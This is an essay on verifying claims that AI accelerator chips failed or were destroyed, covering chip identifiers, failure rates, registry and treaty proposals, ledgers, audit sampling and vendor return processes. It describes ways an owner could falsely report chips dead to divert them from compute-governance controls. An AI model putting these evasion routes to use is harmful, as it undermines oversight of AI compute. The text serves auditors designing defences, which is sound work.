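# Chain of custody for failed, returned and destroyed AI accelerators

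## What must be shown when a chip is reported dead

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used in AI, usually a data-center graphics processing unit (GPU). AI companies run tens of thousands of these chips, and some of them fail. Operators send some failed chips back to the manufacturer and others to repair shops, resellers, recyclers or a shredder. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an object, when, and in what condition. An inspector can fill gaps in the record of a working chip by switching it on and querying it. This is mostly impossible with a failed chip, so the inspector has to rely on what the owner and contractors wrote down.

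An auditor might pick a chip from a company's inventory, ask for its usage log (the record of what the chip did, kept for later checks), and find that the log stops in March. If the company says the chip failed and will produce no more logs, that statement is a claimed death.

The setting comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify rules on the training of large AI models. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the neural-network weights in the chip's memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Chip-producing countries would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. Shavit assumes that a chip owner may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only while still able to appear compliant. Reporting a chip dead would suit such an owner because it would explain why the chip's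 log of saved weights is missing and might leave nothing to inspect.

Nobody operates this system today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that on-chip metering of computation, which is closely related to Shavit's logs, still needs research and has no working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for wide deployment. Customers already report dead GPUs to vendors all the time, though, and they usually have no reason to lie.

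Any of four things could be true behind the company's answer:

1. The chip is dead, and someone has destroyed it.
2. The chip failed, someone repaired it, and it is running again, perhaps for another owner.
3. The chip works and is somewhere else.
4. The company hands over a dead chip as proof, but it is a different chip.

An auditor who has neither a chip nor its log cannot tell whether the chip was destroyed or secretly moved to another site. A company's report that a chip is dead can also be true when made but become false later if the chip is repaired. If the company does produce a dead chip, the auditor must still match it to the missing log, because otherwise the company could use one broken chip to account for several missing ones.

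### From die to server

"Chip" can mean any of several nested objects. The die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. A package encloses the die and, on current data-center GPUs, the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The package sits on a module, a board that also carries the power circuits and is normally the smallest part that a data-center technician swaps. Several modules, often eight, attach to a baseboard, which sits in a server, or node. Some GPUs come on a card instead of a module, and the card plugs directly into a server slot.

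Each level has its own identifiers. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, defines most of those below in the manual for nvidia-smi, the tool operators use to query its GPUs.

| Level | Identifier | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Fused identifier, a number or key written permanently into the silicon at manufacture | Electronic reading, normally from a working chip |
| GPU as software detects it | UUID and per-device identifier | Software query; the UUID matches no printed label |
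| Module or card | Label serial number | Printed label, or software query |
| Baseboard | Its own serial number | Inventory in the server's management controller |
| Server | Chassis serial number | Printed label, or software query |

NVIDIA defines the serial number as the board's identifier and the UUID as the GPU's. Its definitions don't specify what happens to each number when a repair shop moves a GPU package to another board, which is when the difference would matter to an auditor.

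The manual also covers the slot, the module's ID within its server and the bus address, which identify a location rather than a particular piece of hardware. Engineers find these numbers convenient, but they can mislead auditors. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of 55 days on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, names each GPU by server and position. Operators replaced the GPU at "gpu124 GPU#2" on 17 November 2025, and from then on the same name referred to different hardware. A usage log filed under that name would show a gap and then continue with the new GPU, while the removed one would disappear from the record.

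A server's serial number doesn't identify the eight modules inside, because it stays the same when they are replaced. Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with one GPU per node, shows how many more GPUs than positions a machine can have over its life. It held 18,688 GPUs at a time, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020). *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes records for more than 30,000 GPUs over the machine's life, or about 1.6 per position on average. Some GPUs also changed places, and the researchers assigned each of those to the location where it had spent most of its service. They could follow individual GPUs because the data included serial numbers. These came from inventory runs and failure logs, according to *The Use of Variational Inference for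 Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025).

Identifying numbers are available for individual GPU modules. Dell's *PowerEdge* instructions for finding the failed GPU in a ten-GPU server rely on the card's serial number or UUID. A guide from NVIDIA (2023) has separate inventory entries for a baseboard and a single GPU module, each with a serial number field, but warns that some servers' management controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers.

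But someone has to take the reading while the chip still works. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference for its monitoring interface, lists a "GPU is lost" error for a GPU that has lost its connection to the server or otherwise become inaccessible. After that, the auditor has only earlier readings, a printed label that someone could peel off, and whatever a laboratory can recover from the silicon.

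### What "failed" can mean

Operators use the same word for events that differ widely in how permanent they are. The mildest is a job interruption. A training run synchronizes thousands of GPUs, so a single fault can stop all of them, and the cause may be a cable, a network switch or a bug.

A day without activity in a usage log is poor evidence that a GPU is dead, because many faults in the GPU itself sound terminal but go away with a reset. NVIDIA's driver reports faults as numbered XID codes. According to Lablup's table of those codes, restarting the program is enough after a contained memory error, and resetting the GPU clears faults on NVLink, the connection between GPUs. A GPU that has "fallen off the bus", so that the server no longer detects it, needs a reboot. One server in the cluster had GPU failures on 20 October, 9 November and 29 November 2025, and went back to training in between.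 *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,168 GPUs on the University of Illinois supercomputer Delta, describes a fault in a GPU's control processor that kept a server out of use for 23 hours, until a reboot restored it.

A working GPU can appear dead because the hardware around it is faulty. Exxact's *GPU Hardware Failure*, a server vendor's summary of 652 support tickets, attributes more than 200 to faults of this kind in motherboards, slots, risers or power supplies, and more than 80 to defective cards. Workstation cards make up much of that sample, so the proportions may not hold for eight-module servers. Exxact recommends testing the suspect card in another slot or server and a known-good card in the suspect slot, and in principle the same test applies to those servers. If the fault moves with the card, the card is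 defective. An owner who keeps the test results has much better evidence than one who keeps only an error message.

Other GPUs are defective but can still be repaired. Memory faults are the best-documented example. NVIDIA GPUs replace bad rows of memory with spare rows, and NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* sets out when the damage qualifies a GPU for a vendor return (RMA, for return merchandise authorization). A GPU can qualify, for example, if another uncorrectable error occurs in a memory bank that has already used eight replacement rows, or if the GPU has replaced 512 rows in total. NVIDIA's field diagnostic must then confirm the fault. A GPU that meets this standard has run out of spare rows somewhere in its memory, but its die may still compute normally.

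A module can even be repaired without leaving the data center. Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, can switch to a spare memory channel after repeated errors. According to an NVIDIA advisory, pre-return diagnostics on some older Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty channel by programming fuses, after which the GPU works normally. This fuse repair changes what the chip reports during attestation, the signed exchange by which a working chip proves its identity and firmware. Older drivers reject the repaired GPU as a mismatch, so a chip reported as failed can return to service and then fail an identity check for an innocent reason.

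Titan's GPUs had a different defect, in the circuit board. Double-bit memory errors and lost connections turned out to be signs of failing resistors on the GPU board and often led to replacement. In the older batch that Min and colleagues analyzed, 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs had one or the other. Because the resistors are part of the module, not the die, many of those "failed GPUs" may have had an undamaged die. Titan's GPU circuit boards also went through a rework cycle.

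The last condition is a dead die, meaning silicon that no new board, memory repair or reset can restore. Only this condition guarantees that the chip will never compute again. It is also the hardest to establish from a server's error messages, because a GPU can disappear from the system whether its die or its power circuit has failed.

### How often chips die

Fleet operators publish plenty of failure counts, but most of them count interruptions rather than dead chips. In the best-known example, from 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. That is equivalent to about 17 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. It is not an annual death rate of 17%, because not every interruption came from hardware, one bad part can cause several interruptions, and many GPUs recover.

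More recent data from Meta support this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware-related failures. Of the 678 interruptions in the paper's breakdown, HBM memory caused 155 and "Faulty GPU compute", the category closest to a faulty die, caused 50. Even the 50 is a count of interruptions, and one host can cause several. The engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven hosts.

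*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) counts incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months. CUDA errors, a broad class of failures in GPU programs, accounted for 19,968 incidents, GPU memory errors for 188, and "GPU unavailable" for 76. These incident counts do not convert into a rate per chip, but they suggest that only a small share of daily problems could involve a GPU that is actually gone.

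*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a higher figure for IBM's AI clusters, a hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. "Hardware" covers more than GPUs, though, and a part sent to the vendor for repair may well come back.

Lablup's cluster is small enough to follow individual cases. It recorded 17 failure events in 55 days, and the account describes one GPU that operators replaced after the server stopped detecting it. If that was the only replacement, the replacement rate would be a little over 1% a year, though a replaced GPU is not necessarily dead. A single event is compatible with almost any rate from well under 0.1% to about 7%, so the estimate gives only a rough order of magnitude.

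The companies probably have better numbers. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's use of AMD accelerators, lists the hardware-swap rate and the training-failure rate as separate metrics. An auditor would want the swap rate first, then what happened to each swapped module.

Even a low failure rate can hide diverted chips. If 1% of accelerators died each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 1,000 annually. An owner who diverted 50 working chips and reported them dead would raise that total by only 5%, which no auditor could detect from the statistics. An implausibly high death rate would be a reason to investigate, but a normal rate doesn't show that every reported death is real, so each one has to be checked individually.

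### The links in the chain

For a single chip, a full chain of custody needs seven links:

1. The log gap: the time of the last entry, and which chip produced it.
2. The chip identifier: a reading from before the failure that ties the log to a particular module and, ideally, to the die on it.
3. The fault record: error codes, plus the result of a test that separates the GPU from the server around it.
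4. Removal: who took the module out, when, and from which server and position.
5. Shipment: who sent it, to whom, with the module's serial number on the papers.
6. Receipt: confirmation by the other party that this module arrived, and in what condition.
7. Final fate: repair, resale, reuse for parts, or destruction, again for this module by number.

Ordinary warranty returns already produce much of this evidence. Exxact's *RMA Workflow*, which summarizes 2,748 return tickets, describes staff collecting a serial number, evidence of the fault, and shipping details before anything moves. They then track receipt, in-house findings, and the outbound shipment, and close the ticket once the outcome is clear. Because the process is meant to settle warranty claims, it doesn't link the returned part to a usage log, so the owner's records have to supply that link.

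The company that receives a returned chip does not always confirm the fault. Some returns to Exxact passed every in-house test even though the customers had reported credible symptoms, and some GPUs that passed bench tests were later replaced because they failed again at the customer's site. A chip that works on arrival is therefore weak evidence that its owner lied about the failure.

The seven links also have to refer to the same object. If the log identifies a position in a server, the return ticket identifies a module, and the freight papers identify a pallet, the company can produce every document on the list and the auditor still can't tell which chip failed.

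## What verification proposals ask of a dead chip

Most proposals for monitoring AI compute concern where working chips are, who owns them and what they run. They deal with chip failure in a sentence or two, if at all. Those sentences determine when an owner may stop accounting for a chip and what an auditor can demand before then.

### The owner directory

Shavit's plan depends on a directory that lists the owner of every data-center AI chip. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the sizes used for efficient AI training, so an international group of governments could start the directory by counting what comes off their production lines. Other companies then cut and package the silicon, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Once a finished chip reached its final owner, the directory would list its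 unique ID under that owner's name.

From then on, the directory has to be updated, "e.g., when chips are resold or damaged". Shavit doesn't define damage or say what evidence an owner has to send with a report. The same random inspections that test the usage logs also check the directory. The inspector confirms each selected chip's serial number, reads the log and looks for signs of physical tampering.

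How much of this works on a dead chip depends partly on a design choice that Shavit leaves open. The firmware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each set of weights it saves. It can keep the hash in the chip's own permanent memory, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. Hashes on a server would survive the chip, but those stored only on the chip might be lost with it. In that case, an owner who had broken the training rules would have a reason to destroy working chips, because the evidence would be gone even if the owner truthfully reported them dead.

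A footnote covers larger losses. In the "rare scenario" where one owner loses many chips, or many are destroyed beyond recognition, the inspectors or the international group can investigate whether the owner is lying. That would work for a warehouse fire. But the footnote doesn't define "many", and chips ordinarily fail a few at a time, so false reports of dead chips spread among the real failures would never look like a mass loss.

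### Registries that follow a chip to its end

Later proposals extend the record to the end of a chip's life, in varying detail. Ansari describes a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction and rates it "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The rating applies only to the registry, and the entry gives no procedure for showing that a chip was destroyed.

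In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) asks whether developers could escape oversight by spreading a training run over many small sites. One recommended defense is a registry with mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning, an idea Rahman credits to a 2023 report by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. Owners would still report decommissioning themselves. Rahman expects authorities to notice if many location-reporting chips stopped reporting at once, which is again the case of mass loss.

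*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central database of each chip's serial number, past owners, transfers and declared uses. Auditors would visit data centers, sometimes without warning, and software would flag a chip that belonged to one lab but started reporting from another region. The chain-of-custody plan has no step for a chip that fails or goes to a shredder. Presumably the chip would stay under its last owner's name, which is a reasonable default because the owner would remain accountable for it.

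Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, states a similar rule for diverted chips, under which the latest holder in the chain of custody is responsible. For a dead chip, it is hard to decide what releases the holder from responsibility. If handing the chip to a recycler is enough, an owner can end its liability by choosing a careless recycler. If it isn't, the owner needs proof from the recycler that the chip no longer exists.

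*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes the strictest rule, in a draft treaty. Countries would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s into declared facilities. They would submit a register of those chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Broken, defective and surplus chips would count as working chips until the treaty's technical body had arranged certification of their destruction. Owners would need oversight to destroy chips and permission to salvage or resell parts. An owner would gain nothing by reporting a failed chip, because the report alone would not change the register.

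The treaty leaves the approved destruction methods to an annex that nobody has written. The register requires serial numbers only "where available", so some entries might not identify a particular chip. The treaty would also complicate ordinary repairs, because any planned transfer requires 14 days' notice and approval, and as written that would include returning a faulty module to its manufacturer. A large operator does this every week, so the treaty would probably need a standing permission for returns and a rule about what the manufacturer may do with the parts.

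*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a method much closer to current practice. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, would keep a registry of chip owners and pick serial numbers from it at random. The owner of each selected chip would have to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline helps show that the chip was already in the country. A missing or late chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or an on-site audit.

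The plan doesn't say what an owner should do when asked for a chip that failed last year and that the owner no longer has. This would happen fairly often. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 2,000 chips would replace nine a year, and after four years 36 of the original chips would be gone. A request for 100 chips from the original list would include about two of them on average. Investigating every such case would be expensive for BIS, but accepting the owner's word would give smugglers an easy excuse.

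### The ledger

A registry that records departures as well as arrivals is a set of accounts, and the accounts should balance. For one owner over one period:

**opening stock + arrivals − transfers out − vendor returns − verified destructions = chips present**

The starting inventory is hard to establish because owners bought so many chips before any registry existed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that declared chips don't leave. The cameras would regularly record failed modules leaving, so somebody would have to match each one to a return or a destruction.

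According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS already has quantities and end users from license applications and export filings, but these show only cumulative shipments, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Data centers approved under one special program must keep such logs and report twice a year. For most other exported chips, BIS has no regular account of which ones the end users still have.

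Because the equation uses the word "verified", a chip that its owner only reports as dead stays in the stock and has to be on hand for the count, even if it is tagged and locked in a cage. Say an owner starts the year with 100,000 chips and receives 5,000. It transfers 2,000 to another company, returns 600 to the vendor, and has 400 destroyed in front of an inspector. It should have 102,000 left, but the inspector counts 101,950. The owner says the other 50 died and went to a recycler. They count as missing until someone can show what happened to those 50 serial numbers.

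An owner could replace a working module with a dead one from elsewhere without changing the total, so the ledger needs a line for each chip. Auditors also need to compare it with other parties' ledgers. A chip returned to the vendor should appear as an arrival in the vendor's ledger, and a transferred chip as an arrival in the buyer's. If the vendor repairs a returned chip and ships it to a new customer, the chip should appear in that customer's ledger under a traceable number. A chip that left one ledger and never entered another gives the auditor a lead, but the two parties could hide the gap by colluding.

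### Counting chips and weighing plutonium

Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping behind the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how those inspections work. Countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then count items, tip cans to test their weight, use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. They put seals and cameras on stored material so they don't have to remeasure it at every visit. Baker argues that declarations are useful even when false, because a government that has to declare each facility separately must tell a more detailed lie, and one inspection may be enough to expose it.

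The comparison with nuclear material fails when it comes to measurement. Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas, and some of it sticks to the inside of pipes and tanks. Plant operators weigh it and analyze samples, but every measurement has an error, so the books almost never match the physical inventory exactly. An inspector has to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. If a plant handled 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

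Chips can be counted individually, so they resemble the fuel assemblies of a nuclear reactor, which the IAEA tracks by serial number, more than they resemble plutonium in solution, which has to be measured. If 50 modules are missing, measurement error can't be the reason. The cause may well be innocent, such as a mistyped serial number, a module moved without a record, or a repair that put the GPU on a different board. But each of these explanations concerns a particular chip, and an auditor can ask to see that chip. A plutonium plant needs an allowance for normal unexplained losses, but a similar allowance for chips would let an owner divert that many without having to explain where they went.

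Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy for nuclear inspectors to track because they emit radiation. Chip inspectors would lack this advantage, since a GPU in a crate emits none.

This kind of bookkeeping has an encouraging record in nuclear safeguards. Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had made plans to. The serious failures involved secret facilities that were never in the accounts. Falsely reporting a chip as dead would move it out of the accounts and into such a facility, so chips leaving the accounts deserve more attention than those still in their racks.

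### How many claims to inspect

An auditor may not have to examine every dead chip. Suppose that owners report 5,000 deaths in a year and that 200 of the reports are false. If the auditor picks one report at random, the chance that it is genuine is 4,800/5,000, or 0.96. The chance that *n* random picks are all genuine is about 0.96 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report, the auditor needs to bring that figure down to 5%:

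0.96ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 ≈ 73.4

Inspecting 74 chips is therefore enough. Shavit's formula for sampling working chips has the same form. Both formulas assume the auditor could draw the same chip twice. Ruling out repeats lowers the required sample to 73.

If only 20 of the 5,000 reports are false, the chance that one pick is genuine rises to 0.996, and the same formula gives 748 picks. That formula allows the same chip to be picked twice, which matters more in a sample this large. If the auditor instead inspects *n* different chips, each false report has a 1 − *n*/5,000 chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all 20 is roughly that number to the power of 20. Setting this equal to 5% gives about 700 chips, and the exact calculation gives 695. With a tenth as many false reports, the auditor has to inspect almost ten times as many chips.

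Whether 20 chips falsely reported dead matter depends on the limit being enforced. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach that limit in two years on optimistic assumptions, so 20 would be enough. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the cheapest covert setup in Rahman's simulation uses about 75,000 H100s spread over small sites, and 20 chips would make no difference.

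Sampling is also less efficient for small owners. If a company reports 100 chip deaths and four are false, the same 4% as in the first example, the auditor would have to inspect 52 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. A pooled sample of 74 chips from many companies could easily contain only one or two from this company.

If 74 random inspections find no false reports, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than about 200 of the 5,000 reports are false, but there could still be 100 false ones.

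All of these figures assume that an inspector who looks at a false claim will recognize it. This is easy when the owner can't produce the chip, but much harder when the owner produces a dead chip with the right label. Avellar and Grunewald warn inspectors about serial numbers moved from one chip to another and about replicas carrying the correct number. If inspectors recognize only half of the false claims they examine, the detectable share falls from 4% to 2% and the required sample grows from 74 to 149. If they can't recognize a certain kind of substitution at all, no sample is large enough to catch it.

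Mistakes in the other direction are also likely. Exxact found that some chips with genuine faults pass bench tests. If 2% of genuine claims involved such chips, a sample of 74 would contain one or two of them. A single chip that passes should therefore lead to more questions and probably a larger sample.

### Inspection has to come before destruction

The calculation also assumes that the chips still exist. Suppose the owners have already shredded 4,500 of the 5,000 when the auditor arrives, and all 200 false claims are for chips listed as shredded. The auditor could examine all 500 remaining chips and would find them all dead, so the probability of catching a false claim would be zero.

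Drawing the sample from the full list of 5,000 doesn't help. About 67 of the 74 selected chips would already be scrap, and for those the auditor could check only a certificate of destruction, a contractor's signed statement that the listed items were destroyed. The sample would very probably include some of the false claims, but their certificates would look like all the others. An owner who understood this and falsely declared chips dead would report them destroyed as quickly as possible.

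The order of events has to prevent that. The owner reports a chip dead and sets it aside. The auditor waits until the list for that period is closed, draws the sample, and examines the selected chips while the rest stay in storage. Then someone destroys the whole batch in front of a witness. Otherwise, the owner could still divert a chip that the auditor didn't select, or have a dead one repaired.

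Baker outlines "elimination inspections" for cases where an owner falsely reports that chips have been melted. Inspectors would attend a specified destruction procedure, and unattended surveillance equipment would record it. Baker offers the scheme as evidence that verification could work, not as a recommendation. The procedure would need a precise definition of what counts as destroyed. Even after years of mutual inspections, the United States and Russia disagreed in 2001 over whether the US had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile.

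Baker suggests a compulsory storage period as an alternative to elimination inspections, long enough that the chips would be unusable or obsolete by the time anyone destroyed them. This idea looks weaker in 2026 than in 2023. Rahman finds that the best hardware for covert distributed training is often NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020, because it is cheap, plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. Old chips would stay useful even longer under a treaty that slowed hardware progress. Storage is still worthwhile because it keeps the chip where an inspector can find it.

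### Cost and confidentiality

The expense of inspecting a sample of this size looks modest, though operators are likely to object to it. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central site. At that rate, one inspector could check 74 chips in about a month, and five could check all 5,000 in a year. In the same estimate, Shavit assumes there are 10 million AI chips worldwide. If owners replaced 0.45% of those each year, 45 inspectors could check all 45,000 removed chips. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

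Both inputs are uncertain. The replacement rate comes from a single site and amounts to about five GPUs a year. The workload estimate is for chips with readable logs, and a dead chip whose identity is in doubt might take a laboratory days to examine. Still, examining every dead chip rather than a sample isn't obviously impractical, and it would remove the problem of rare false claims.

Another objection is that inspections would disrupt data centers. For working chips, Avellar and Grunewald point out that data centers already swap modules routinely, and that BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock while it held the original. They concede that embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Inspecting a failed chip would be less disruptive because the module is already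 out of service. The burden is delay, since the owner can't exchange the chip under warranty or sell it for parts until an inspector has seen it.

Confidentiality is the more sensitive matter, because AI companies don't want foreign or government inspectors near their servers. Shavit proposes moving the selected chips to a neutral site after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. This should be easier with a dead accelerator than a live one. Its high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the model weights it held are gone.

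Baker adds that governments have accepted more intrusive verification before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based and admitted each other's inspectors, under escort and with checks on their equipment. But they did so because they feared nuclear war, and Baker acknowledges that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI while AI is a lower priority for them.

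A register of dead chips would also reveal how large a company's fleet is and how often a particular vendor's products fail. Moving chips to a neutral site would not prevent this, so the verifier would have to keep the register itself secret, including from competitors of the companies that fill it in.

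## Vendor returns and the records they create

Vendors already keep something close to a register of failed chips, because they have to decide which ones to replace for free. An owner who reports a working GPU dead and returns it gives up that GPU, so an owner who wants to divert it has to send something else, send nothing, or pay to keep the part. NVIDIA and the server maker Dell publish enough of their terms to show where each of these is possible.

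### From error code to return number

A failure often first appears as an XID code in the log of the owner's server. The message identifies the GPU only by its bus address, so somebody has to look up which module is installed there. The next step is testing. For XID 13, an exception in the graphics engine, NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* recommend running the company's monitoring software and field diagnostic.

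NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), an older edition of its return guide for data-center GPUs, asks the owner for two files. A script produces the first by gathering system messages, a list of connected devices and the output of nvidia-smi. Owners should run the script right after the fault. If it hangs, they should restart the machine, run it again and send both versions of the file. The second file, fieldiag.log, comes from the field diagnostic, which tests the GPU's arithmetic units, its data transfers and all the memory that programs can use. The diagnostic runs only with the memory's error correction switched on, and NVIDIA rejects claims for faults that appear only when it is off. Leaving out a file may delay a claim but doesn't automatically end it.

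nvidia-smi normally reports a serial number and a UUID, so the first file can link a fault to a particular module. But the owner runs both tools on its own machine, and the guide describes no signature or other protection against editing, so an auditor should treat the files as the owner's unverified account.

Dell's support staff can partly cross-check a customer's fault report. The customer sends nvidia-smi output showing the fault, and Dell looks for the same serial number in a separate hardware report from the server. NVIDIA's *Locating GPU Serial Number* (2023) explains how to find the number through the management controllers of HPE and Lenovo servers as well. Faking a fault consistently in both the output and the hardware report takes more work than editing one text file, although the owner controls both.

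Next, the owner opens a support case, which NVIDIA numbers and attaches to the customer's contract. A separate entitlement record, which proves that the customer has paid for support, identifies the account, the product and, "when applicable", the serial number. Before a return can start, an engineer must confirm the coverage and establish through troubleshooting that the part needs replacing. The RMA number then issued identifies the transaction, and it can be linked to a specific part only if someone attached the correct serial number.

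NVIDIA's list of parts that customers may replace on its own DGX H100 and H200 servers includes fans, power supplies, drives and several others, but not GPUs. A visiting technician would therefore often remove the GPU, arriving once the customer has the replacement. The auditor then has a witness to the removal from outside the owner's staff.

| Step | Record | Who creates it | Usual identifier | Who could falsify it |
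|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | XID message, event log | Owner's server | Bus address or slot | Owner |
| Diagnosis | Bug-report file, fieldiag.log | Owner, with NVIDIA's tools | Module serial number, UUID | Owner |
| Support case and warranty check | Case and entitlement records | Vendor, partly from the owner's statements | Case number, account, sometimes a serial number | Vendor, or an owner who supplies a false number |
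| Return approval | RMA notice | Vendor | RMA number | Vendor |
| Removal | Maintenance ticket or technician's report | Owner or technician | Server and slot, ideally the serial number | Whoever did the swap |
| Shipment | Return label, tracking record | Vendor and carrier | RMA and tracking numbers | Owner, who packs the box |
| Receipt and test | Receiving entry, test result | Vendor or its contractor | RMA number, ideally the serial number | Vendor or its contractor |
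| Outcome | Entry for repair, replacement, credit or scrap | Vendor | Not public | Vendor |

NVIDIA doesn't publish its forms for removal, receipt and outcome, so the entries for those steps describe what a vendor would ordinarily keep. Before approval, almost all the evidence comes from the owner. The vendor's receiving entry is probably the most valuable record for an auditor, because the vendor has little reason to record a dead chip that never arrived.

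### When the diagnostic can't run or finds nothing

A module that no longer responds to the server can't produce a fieldiag.log. NVIDIA's guide instructs the owner to provide a written account of which application was running, how the GPU failed, how often it happened and whether the board has visible damage. The owner also has to report the steps it took to rule out the server as the cause, such as checking the power cables, reseating the board and trying it in another machine. Claims about unresponsive modules therefore depend most heavily on the owner's word.

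The server's management controller can supply some of the missing evidence, because it runs separately from the main operating system. Lenovo's *Collecting log data* describes how to download an inventory, event logs and sensor readings from the controller of a single compute tray. If the inventory lists a GPU's serial number on Monday but not on Tuesday, it shows when the GPU disappeared, but not whether it failed or a technician removed it while it still worked. A power fault logged just before the GPU disappeared would be better evidence of failure.

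Most public examples come from owners of the DGX Spark, a desktop computer, so they are only a rough guide to data-center practice. In the forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner couldn't reach the firmware settings needed for the field diagnostic, so had only the bug-report file, and pointed to an earlier case with the same error that had ended in a return. In *DGX-Spark Fielding*, support staff judged a unit eligible for return based on failed test logs that its owner had uploaded. The owner had also typed the serial number into the post. Approval on these terms shows that the evidence looked plausible, but the vendor can't confirm the fault until it has the hardware.

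Other suspect GPUs pass the test. NVIDIA treats a pass as a sign that the hardware is sound and that software may be at fault, and it asks for data showing that the failure follows the board. A pass isn't conclusive, though, and NVIDIA wants the data partly to fix any weakness in its tests. Dell warns that a different tool, the diagnostic in NVIDIA's monitoring software, can miss errors that are unusual, depend on a particular workload or take a long time to appear. Exxact has likewise seen credible faults that its bench tests didn't reproduce.

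If the vendor finds no fault in a returned chip, the chip may well be working, and the vendor could send it back to the same customer or add it to a stock of refurbished parts. The owner's registry should therefore list the chip as "returned", not "dead".

### The replacement arrives first

Idle servers are expensive, so vendors often ship the new part before they have received the old one, which is called advance replacement. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), NVIDIA ships the part by the next business day after it approves the return, and customers can pay for a four-hour service. The replacement comes with packaging and a return label for the failed part.

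The customer has ten days from delivery to hand the failed part to the carrier. If the customer misses that deadline, NVIDIA treats the replacement as a purchase and invoices the customer at the current list price. NVIDIA can also extend the deadline or waive the return in writing.

A charge like this gives an honest customer a strong incentive to return a dead module, which they have no use for. It does less to deter someone who wants an unrecorded GPU, because the penalty is only the price of a new one. An owner could claim that a working GPU had failed, receive a replacement, ignore the return label and pay the invoice. The owner would then have two working GPUs and a support case that records one of them as dead. The invoice would show that the GPU was never returned, so an auditor should ask the vendor for records of charges and waivers as well as approvals.

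Customers also meet the deadline when they hand over the box, before anyone at NVIDIA has opened it. A customer could have packed a different broken module, as in some warranty frauds, and the tracking record would look the same. An auditor therefore needs the vendor to confirm the serial number of the module it found in the box.

### Paying to keep a failed GPU

For security reasons, some customers can't let a failed part leave the building, so vendors sell them the right to keep it. Some of these services cover GPUs as well as storage drives.

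Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024) describes a contract that customers buy for each server. When a GPU fails, Dell replaces it under warranty and the customer keeps the old one. Dell can ask for the part's identification number (PPID), but will also accept "adequate detail" to validate the failure. The customer is responsible for destroying the old GPU, but the contract doesn't require them to send Dell proof of destruction.

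Dell limits the service to one repair per server under each contract. A customer can keep up to 5% of the GPUs in its covered servers, or one GPU if that is more. Recalled parts and replacements that Dell initiates don't qualify. Dell can also cancel the service if a customer's requests materially exceed the component's standard failure rate, which Dell monitors constantly.

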